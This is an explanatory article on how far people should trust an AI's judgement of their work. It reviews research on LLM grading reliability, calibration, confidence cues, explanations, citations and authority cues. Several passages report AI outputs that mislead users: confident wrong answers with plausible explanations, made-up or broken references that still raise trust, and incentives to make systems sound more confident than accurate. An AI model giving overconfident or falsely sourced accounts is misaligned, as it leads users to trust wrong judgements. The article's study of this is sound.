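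Almost all of the error is disagreement with the human markers that the model repeats on every run, so more runs cannot fix it. Some of it may be the markers' fault. On these figures, the founder should read 7.8 as "around 8, give or take more than a point and a half". The exam itself uses a coarser scale. Markers award each of five skills a multiple of 40, so there are only 26 possible totals, which do not include 780, the equivalent of 7.8.

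A system can also produce the same score every time without being accurate. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are, and Sunkavalli used 0.7. Lowering it to zero removed 38 to 100 per cent of the variation between runs, depending on the model, but changed the average severity by no more than 9 points. A founder who tests such a system by submitting the plan twice could get 7.8 both times and conclude that the score is reliable.

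Breaking a score into sub-scores does not necessarily help, because when a model gives several in a single answer, its overall impression can influence all of them (a halo effect). Asking about each skill separately roughly halved this effect in the cheaper models. Human markers show the same effect, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models were worse.

### Newer models and other tasks

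Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,000 American school essays. They also tested four Anthropic models, three of them newer than any in Sunkavalli's audit, on 50 of those essays. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best open-weight model reached 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, almost the same as the 0.745 reported for pairs of human markers, but with only 50 essays the confidence interval is wide, from 0.588 to 0.853.

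The open-weight models also rarely used the ends of the scale. Of their marks, 97 per cent were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 per cent for the human markers. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had given a 6, and 2.15 to those that people had given a 1. A mark near the middle of the scale from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the work is of middling quality.

Human marks are also an imperfect measure of quality. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to convert word counts into marks, and these marks, based on length alone, reached an agreement of 0.688 with the human marks, higher than any open-weight model. Longer essays may have been better on average, but some of the models' apparent error may come from giving less credit for length than the human markers did.

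How closely AI marking matches human marking depends heavily on the type of work. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* that models ranked answers to structured physics questions much as people did, with rank correlations above 0.6. For physics essays, the models' ranking had almost no relation to the human one. Showing the models example essays with their marks brought the average AI mark close to the human average but did not improve the ranking.

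A set of marks can therefore have the right average and spread even when individual marks are wrong. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives out those marks in reverse order gets the correct average and spread but ranks the essays backwards. They also point out that unreliable human marks limit how well any system can agree with them, so the models' failings don't fully explain the essay result.

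AI ratings can be better than human ones when there is something definite to measure. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) found that language models repeated the familiar patterns of human raters when they judged people one at a time without clear standards. When the models had objective but noisy signs of performance, they were substantially more accurate than human raters, partly because concern for the employee affected them less. They also did better when they rated several people together. A score for a business plan therefore probably deserves more weight if the plan contains sales figures or if the system has compared it with other plans.

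### Calibration

Stated confidence raises a different problem, because it can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judgement turns out to be right. Suppose an AI system has given 200 verdicts that somebody has since checked:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
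| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 20 points |

The system is well calibrated at 60 per cent and overconfident at 95. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by its number of verdicts:

$$\frac{50 \times 0 + 50 \times 10 + 100 \times 20}{200} = 12.5 \text{ points}$$

Well-calibrated confidence figures are useful only if they also help separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. The system in the table is right 70 per cent of the time overall, so it could be perfectly calibrated by stating "70%" every time, but the founder would then not know which verdicts to check. The figures in the table are inflated, but they do discriminate a little, since verdicts at 95 per cent are right more often than those at 60.

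Both ideas apply only to verdicts that people can check. If the AI is 85 per cent confident that the plan contains no evidence of demand, a careful reader can check whether that is true. But there may be no fact that settles whether the plan deserves 7.8, so 85 per cent confidence in that score has no clear meaning unless the system defines one, such as the chance that an expert panel's score would fall within a point of the AI's.

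Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), measured two gaps between models and their users. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's confidence and users' confidence in its answer. If the model's internal probabilities put an answer at 70 per cent and a fluent explanation leaves the user 90 per cent sure, the gap is 20 points. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the user's does. A model's internal probabilities can therefore contain useful information about its reliability that never reaches the user.

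### High confidence and wrong advice

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI described as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence matched its accuracy on eight of the 20, where it was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. On seven, its confidence was misleading, as it was either wrong and highly confident or right and only slightly confident. On the other five, it was moderately confident.

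The AI's suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points (confidence interval 18 to 23) when the AI sounded sure of its correct suggestions and unsure of its wrong ones. When this pattern was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points, and the interval included zero. Participants who started with the right answer were more likely to switch to a wrong suggestion if the AI sounded sure, although most still kept their own answer. Those who started with a wrong answer mostly rejected a correct suggestion if the AI sounded unsure.

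The 18-point gap cannot all be attributed to confidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the two groups of puzzles may have differed in other ways, including how many of the suggestions were right. Fregosi and colleagues also applied calibration to single answers, counting every correct suggestion with low confidence as miscalibrated. That rule would count all 30 correct verdicts in the 60 per cent row of the table above as miscalibrated, even though exactly 60 per cent of the verdicts in that row were correct. The experiment is about how well confidence separates right advice from wrong, which may matter more to users than calibration does.

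Participants also rated each suggestion's usefulness from 1 to 4. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87. The difference between well-matched and misleading confidence was much smaller, 2.21 against 2.09. A company that chose its wording by user ratings would therefore have more reason to make its system sound confident than to make its stated confidence accurate.

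Fregosi and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that making an AI look more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's decisions. This could happen if people give too little weight to stated probabilities, because exaggeration would then offset their caution. Exaggeration would help most with a system that is usually right, but it would also make that system's mistakes more persuasive.

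*Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key* (Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes, 2025) tested 441 people without special expertise on an uncertain classification task with help from an algorithm. Some saw numerical information, such as how certain the algorithm was, some saw verbal explanations of the kind a language model writes, and some saw both. Either kind of explanation improved decisions. The numbers helped people notice uncertainty and errors, but people followed the advice much less than the stated certainty would have justified. People who saw verbal explanations followed the advice more, with a greater risk of overreliance. Combining the two raised reliance further and increased blind trust, so adding a confidence figure to a written assessment may not make readers more careful.

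### Probabilities or explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with explanations on two kinds of problem. In the first comparison, 100 university students solved ten visual puzzles by completing patterns of shapes. Twenty worked without AI. The other four groups of 20 saw an AI's answers. One group saw only the answers, while the other three also saw either a language model's explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

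When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities rejected its answer and found the right one 37.5 per cent of the time (30 of 80 cases), compared with 16.2 per cent (13 of 80) for students who saw language-model explanations. Each group had 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers. The difference across the four AI groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The probabilities and explanations also came from different AI systems, so the two groups may not have seen the same mistakes.

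Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with AI help, which ranged from 53.5 to 60.5 per cent. One reason is that students who saw probabilities also accepted fewer correct answers than those who saw explanations (75.8 per cent against 84.2 per cent). With an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time, these rates produce an accuracy of 60.5 per cent with probabilities and 57 per cent with explanations. If the same rates held for a better AI, explanations would lead to higher accuracy once the AI was right more than about 72 per cent of the time, because there would be more correct answers to accept and fewer errors to catch.

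The students do not seem to have used all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent instead of 60.5 if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's. They worked this out afterwards from the same students' answers, so it shows what might be possible, not how well the rule would work on new puzzles.

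The result reversed on verbal problems. Another 80 students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was again right on six. Students who saw the language model's explanations got 72.5 per cent right, while those who saw probabilities got 47.0 per cent, about the same as the 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the AI's answer.

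Readers can compare an explanation of a verbal argument with the question because both are in words, but they have to translate an explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. The probabilities also differed in quality. On the visual puzzles, they were often spread over several options. On the LSAT questions, the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities gave students little help in spotting its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the explanations at once, so they could not tell how much each change mattered.

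In an earlier experiment with 27 students, explanations made the students more confident in their decisions but no more accurate. They solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

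### Verbal hedges

An AI system can also express doubt in words. Words avoid the false precision of "85 per cent", but two readers may take "fairly confident" to mean quite different things. Percentages are also open to interpretation. Fregosi and colleagues chose verbal labels partly because one earlier study had treated 75 per cent as high confidence and another had treated it as medium.

In a 2024 experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers included first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and were less inclined to agree with it. Whether hedging helps depends on where the hedges appear. A system that hedges everything gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another, and may put them off good advice, as low confidence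 did in the logic puzzles.

Hedging can make an adviser look more expert. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless certainty seemed reasonable in the situation. Forecasters who made several predictions could also appear more expert by varying their confidence, even if this lowered their average confidence. If people judge AI systems in the same way, a system that states high confidence about the plan's arithmetic and low confidence about its market could seem more expert than one that states 95 per cent confidence about both.

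## Report formatting, explanations and citations

The report on the founder's business plan is longer than the bare 7.8/10, has headings and perhaps a chart, gives reasons for the verdict and lists sources. Any of these could make the founder take the verdict more seriously. Researchers have tested length, charts, reasons and citations while holding the underlying judgement or message fixed, though people rather than an AI wrote some of the texts. They have hardly tested headings, bullet points and tables in this way.

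### Length

Good assessments tend to be longer than bad ones, so a preference for long assessments may just be a preference for good ones. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two AI-generated texts was also the better one in 99.3 per cent of the pairs that people compared, but people chose the better one only 66.9 per cent of the time. They would have done much better by always picking the longer text, so they can't have been relying on length alone. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which text was longer, but making a text longer may also make it more useful, so they still could not separate the effects of length and substance.

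AI judges can give longer answers higher scores without rewarding length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that six AI judges all tended to score longer answers to the same question higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. The longer answers scored higher because they covered more of the marking criteria. When one model wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875. Human raters in *PARIKSHA* (2024) slightly favoured the longer of two AI answers, perhaps for a similar reason.

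Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, avoided this problem by making reviews longer without adding content. They padded ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference, or overseen their reviewing, to rate either an original review or a padded one.

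The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The biggest effect was on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, which rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale even though the padding covered nothing new. Ratings of how well the review supported its claims rose by 0.31.

The experiment is a close parallel to the business-plan report because a peer review is also a written judgement of somebody's work. The raters were experts in the field, but padding still influenced their ratings. However, they rated the quality of the review, and the experiment did not measure whether padding changed their opinion of the paper. A founder could likewise find a long report more thorough and still reject its verdict.

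Padding also seems to matter less than whether the verdict is favourable. In a separate analysis, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points lower when the reviews recommended rejection than when they recommended acceptance.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make those answers more accurate.

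### Headings, bullet points and tables

Chat systems often break up their answers with headings and lists, but few experiments have changed the layout of an AI judgement without changing its wording. Recent studies have mostly kept the layout constant or changed it along with the text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers ranged from 48 to 213 words and varied in their use of paragraphs and lists. It therefore asked ChatGPT for a single paragraph, so that these differences would not interfere with the features being tested.

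*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compared human-written posts with AI-altered ones. The altered posts had 42 per cent more words and 92 per cent more paragraphs on average, as well as more line breaks and punctuation. Readers rated the two kinds almost equally trustworthy, with narrow confidence intervals. This is some evidence that a more elaborate layout does not greatly increase trust, but the AI also changed the wording, so readers might have liked the shorter paragraphs and disliked the prose.

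*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that form matters more when checking becomes tiring. Human evaluators assessed answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, and wrong answers that were fluent and well organised passed as credible. They also tended to conflate separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. But both the tasks and the assessment form changed each round, so the study cannot show how much the layout contributed.

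A controlled test could present the same sentences as continuous prose or under headings. A change in people's decisions would not prove that the headings had impressed them, because the headings might have helped them understand the report. If the business-plan report has only one line under its heading for demand, for example, the founder may notice the gap more easily than in a long paragraph. Researchers would therefore need to measure understanding as well as belief. They have also disagreed about whether charts persuade people by impressing them or by helping them understand.

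### Charts and technical language

Tal and Wansink (2014) claimed that even trivial graphs make a message more convincing. Their participants read about a new drug, and some also saw a bar chart that added no information. According to the press release quoted by the blog Wash Park Prophet (2014), 96.6 per cent of people who saw the chart believed that the drug worked, compared with 67.7 per cent of those who did not. FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014) reports that, in another experiment, people expected a drug to last 5.9 hours if they saw its chemical formula and 3.8 hours if they did not. Tal and Wansink attributed these effects to the scientific look of charts and formulas.

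The drug experiments had small samples. Science 2.0's *Do you believe in science?* reports 61 participants in one of them, and Spokane Public Radio's *Just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible* (2014) reports 57 in the one with the formula. In groups of about 30, a gap of 29 percentage points is only about nine people.

Dragicevic and Jansen (2018, *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*) suspected that the chart had helped people understand how well the drug worked. In one version of the text, the drug cut the share of people who fell ill from 87 per cent to 47 per cent. It is easier to see that this nearly halves the risk from two bars than from the numbers, which take some arithmetic. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule out this explanation by asking people, about half an hour later, to recall the percentage reduction, and found no clear difference between the groups.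 Dragicevic and Jansen objected that remembering a number from the text is different from understanding it. The recall result was also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17 points worse with the chart to 30 points better.

Four replications of the chart experiments, with 623 participants in total, included a test of understanding. Participants had, in effect, to estimate how many of 20 people who would otherwise fall ill would still do so if they took the drug. For the 87 and 47 per cent figures, the answer is about 11. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably only very slightly.

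The replications could not match the original setting exactly, because Tal and Wansink did not report the instructions they used. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempts. Dragicevic and Jansen did not repeat the formula experiment, so their results count against the claim about charts but do not test the claim about formulas.

There is some evidence that irrelevant mathematics impresses people who cannot evaluate it. Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of research from the abstracts of two published papers. He gave one abstract an extra sentence containing an equation that made no sense in context. People tended to rate the research more highly with the equation, but it had no effect on raters with technical degrees, as Mother Jones' *How technical sounding nonsense can boost your career prospects*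 (2012) also reports. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, since the other raters were less able to judge the equation.

Dragicevic and Jansen also cite studies in which irrelevant neuroscience made scientific explanations more satisfying, and in which jargon made messages about unproven medical remedies more persuasive. The evidence for brain images is weaker. McCabe and Castel reported that a brain image made articles about science more convincing, but a replication with 197 people, described in Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *The Replication Crisis*, found no sign of an effect.

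None of these experiments used an AI's judgement, but they suggest that a "demand elasticity coefficient" in the business-plan report could impress a founder who doesn't know what it means, while a plain bar chart of the plan's sub-scores would probably have little effect.

### Stated reasons

If people respond to the quality of an AI's reasons, those reasons should increase agreement with right judgements more than with wrong ones.

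In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people a table of facts about a series of individuals. Half predicted whether school students would pass a class, and half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written neutrally, persuasively, or in what the prompt called "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The researchers used only cases where the model made the same prediction under all three instructions, so that only the explanation varied.

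People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Making the explanation more persuasive did not increase this further. The increase was statistically uncertain for the persuasive version, and there was no clear increase for the propaganda version. None of the explanations detectably changed accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because people who saw explanations followed more of the wrong predictions as well as more of the right ones.

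The explanations in the strongest version may have been too exaggerated. One describes a 28-year-old executive wielding her college degree "like a sword of triumph". Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which regularly reminded them that the AI made mistakes. A founder gets no such feedback on a business plan, so exaggerated explanations might work better there.

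The neutral explanations may also have benefited from their layout. In the published example for the executive, the neutral text is a numbered list with bold headings, while both persuasive texts are in ordinary paragraphs. If this difference was common, some of the neutral version's effect could have come from looking like a report.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance* tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. In its main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real web pages. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta, and how confident they were in their final answers when Theta was wrong.

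| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated how well each explanation justified its answer, and the average was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, with 27.6 per cent wanting to ask one when there was an explanation and 65.3 per cent when there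 was not.

The last row is the closest to a report. Compared with a bare answer, an explanation with sources raised agreement with right answers by almost 13 points. It barely changed agreement with wrong answers, but people became more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the answers in these three cases 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions probably helped people notice the mistakes, although the two groups of answers were also to different questions.

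*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites an earlier fact-checking experiment with a similar result, in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model supplied evidence for them. Explanations can help more when readers can compare them with something, as they could on the verbal problems in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. The founder can check a reason such as "the plan includes no customer interviews" by rereading the plan, but would need outside evidence to check "most firms in this market fail within two years".

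### Empty reasons

An experiment suggests that giving a reason can make people more likely to agree to a request even if the reason contains no information. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had researchers approach people at a photocopier and ask to go first. For requests to copy five pages, 60 per cent of people agreed when the researchers gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researchers said they were in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the researchers said they had to make copies, which is true of anybody who wants to use a photocopier.

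The effect disappeared when the favour was larger. With 20 pages to copy, 24 per cent agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42 per cent agreed when they heard that the person was in a rush. The usual interpretation is that people respond to the familiar form of a request plus a reason when the favour is small, and pay attention to the reason itself when agreeing would inconvenience them. The five-page groups were also small, with only about 15 people each.

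An AI might give an empty reason such as "demand is a weakness because the plan does not establish sufficient demand". Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of this kind in a nutrition app, and participants reported about as much trust with them as with real explanations. The experiment had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

The photocopier study measured whether people would do a stranger a favour, not whether they would believe a judgement. Its result for the larger favour also suggests that an empty reason would have less effect on a founder about to invest their savings than on someone skimming the report. Theta's explanations contained facts and figures, so they show that people accept wrong reasons, which is a different weakness from accepting empty ones.

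### Citations and trust

An answer that refers to "research" or "experts" can gain some of the authority of a citation without citing anything. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from public collections of chatbot conversations. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a relevant reply, 31.9 per cent referred to an outside authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a written web address. The gap may be smaller than this, because the saved conversations omitted some sources that users saw on screen.

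Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of reference links while keeping the text of the answers the same. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as inflation and gun control, with or without links. The links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken links and made-up references raised trust just as much as valid ones. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but this did not make them more wary of bad references.

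The effect varied by topic. When each topic was analysed separately, trust and sharing increased significantly for only three of the nine. Li and Aral also gave some participants a general explanation of how the AI search works, which had no effect on average. The explanation described the system's use of high-quality web results but gave people no reason to believe a particular answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search had found for that answer, while others saw random pages from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily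 be due to chance, so a long list of sources may add little trust beyond what a single source adds.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, citations added 0.394 points and their being random took away 0.268, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of none. The true difference could be zero, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 and the analysis treats ten ratings from the same person as independent.

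Li and Aral's larger experiment is better evidence that bad references can raise trust. The two results are compatible because a made-up reference may look relevant, whereas a random page from another question often won't.

### Checking the sources

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8 per cent), and they reported less trust in the answers they checked. Participants chose which answers to check, so this result doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source, so low trust could have led to checking. Some questions may also invite both doubt and checking, and some people are more suspicious in general.

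The number of citations was random, but participants chose whether to check them. With five citations, 58 per cent of people checked at least once, compared with 25 per cent of people with one. The group with five citations also trusted the answers slightly more on average. This is weak evidence that checking does not greatly reduce trust, because the extra citations might have raised trust enough to hide a loss from checking. Participants who checked a random citation also did not trust later answers any less.

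To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to assign some people to check, or make checking easier for them. *PaperTrail* (2026) took the second approach, with an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about scientific papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants used both this interface and a simpler one. They reported trusting the AI less with the more detailed interface, by 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance on it did not detectably change. The experiment could have missed a change in behaviour, because the sample was small and several participants edited little of the AI's text in the time they had.

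In the Theta experiment, adding sources to a bare wrong answer did reduce agreement with it, from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could often find the right answer there, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0 per cent of the time if they had clicked on a source and 24.2 per cent if they had not. This comparison has the same weakness as Ding and colleagues', because more careful people may have clicked more.

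Users can also challenge the AI directly. Biswas and Lin classified 28.7 per cent of the relevant replies as asking for support or disputing the answer. But a user who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same system that made the claim, and the saved conversations do not show whether any users checked other sources.

### References in nine chat systems

A list of references should reassure readers more when it comes from some AI systems than from others. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine chat systems in July 2025. They scored the 1,517 references in the answers for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective they were, with a maximum score of 20. ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48, while Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS averaged 11.65.

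The number of references partly depended on the product's design. Claude gave exactly ten for every question, which Ouyang and Narechania suspect was a fixed setting, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1. If the business-plan report came from a system that always lists ten sources, the founder could not judge from the length of the list how much evidence the system had found.

References can also look better than they are. Those from Qwen, an Alibaba model, had the second-highest average for authority, at 3.22 out of 4, but the lowest for relevance, at 2.03. A page from a respected organisation that barely addresses the question would fit this pattern, and a reader who looked only at the organisation's name would not notice the problem.

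Ouyang and Narechania then asked 12 students to use all nine systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, but didn't mention the references to them. For every system, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the low rates are consistent with the larger experiments, where people checked about a tenth of ChatGPT's cited answers and about a quarter of Theta's.

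## Authority cues and source credibility

A founder who sees a respected organisation's name in the report's references may take the verdict more seriously without opening the link. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy people think a source is. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students identical articles and changed only the stated source. One article, on atomic submarines, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Students' opinions moved further towards the article when the source was credible, although they learned about as much from it either way. Four weeks later, the difference in opinion had disappeared.

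Expertise and trustworthiness don't always go together. A bank's adviser may know a lot about investment funds but still have a reason to recommend the bank's own. People may judge an AI system's expertise and trustworthiness by the label "AI", a claim to expertise, a link to an institution, a published accuracy figure, and whether several systems agree.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

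*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes two opposite reactions to advice from a machine. Algorithm aversion is resistance to relying on an algorithm even when it clearly outperforms people. Algorithm appreciation is a greater readiness to follow the same advice when it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* recounts the best-known evidence for both distrust of AI and preference for it. A 2015 paper found that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's, while a 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from AI. Both findings can be true because someone can start with a high opinion of an algorithm and lose it quickly after seeing a mistake.

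The weight people give an AI's judgement also depends on the kind of decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies covering 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50. A founder might therefore prefer an AI to check the arithmetic in a business plan, but want a person's advice on whether to quit a job for the business.

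People seem warier of AI advice when they have to act on it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a meta-analysis found that people generally preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but had no significant preference when they were only evaluating it. Experiments that only collect ratings may therefore miss some of the resistance to AI.

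Averages across all these situations are hard to interpret. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 results, but argues that resistance depends strongly on context and is changing quickly. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes people both underusing good systems and relying too much on poor ones.

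### The label "AI"

Telling people they are dealing with an AI may do little to make them resist it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. The results rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8 per cent remembered it afterwards.

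Labels can change what people think of a text. In a British experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), readers considered an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, though the label had little wider effect. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judging fallacies gave higher trust ratings under a human label than under an AI label, and familiarity with AI did not seem to protect them from this bias.

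The writing can matter more than the label saying who wrote it. Readers in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) preferred AI-written relationship advice to human-written advice, even when the label named the wrong author. But 31 per cent of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

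Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how the stated source of a judgement affects people who have to correct it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithm had.

The mark of 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh for a student with four correct answers, who deserved an 8, and too lenient for a student with one, who deserved a 2. The page showed the student's five answers and whether each was correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark. Each teacher saw one exercise and then gave their own mark. The table shows how far these marks were from the fair one, on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out.

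| Original mark | Colleague label | Algorithm label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.200 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they came from the algorithm. Anchoring on the 5 cannot explain this, because both groups saw the same number. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22 per cent larger under the algorithm label (an adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by 1.384). Before adjusting for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, the difference was only 14 per cent. Random assignment should already have made the groups similar, so the large change after adjustment makes the size of the effect less certain.

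The label made no significant difference to lenient marks, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a model that combined both cases, however, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error. Whichever label they saw, teachers ended up further from the fair mark on lenient errors than on harsh ones, possibly because they were reluctant to take marks away from a student.

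Teachers stayed closer to the algorithm's harsh mark than to the colleague's, even though they rated the algorithm's ability lower in both the harsh and the lenient case. They were also, on average, slightly unwilling to allow AI grading in general (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5).

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent. They report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's, but that the gap was smaller for harsh marks. A smaller gap doesn't explain why teachers followed the algorithm more than they followed the colleague. In their statistical analysis, the researchers attribute 73 per cent of the effect to teachers rating the algorithm's ability higher, which contradicts the reported ratings. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify leaving its mark unchanged.

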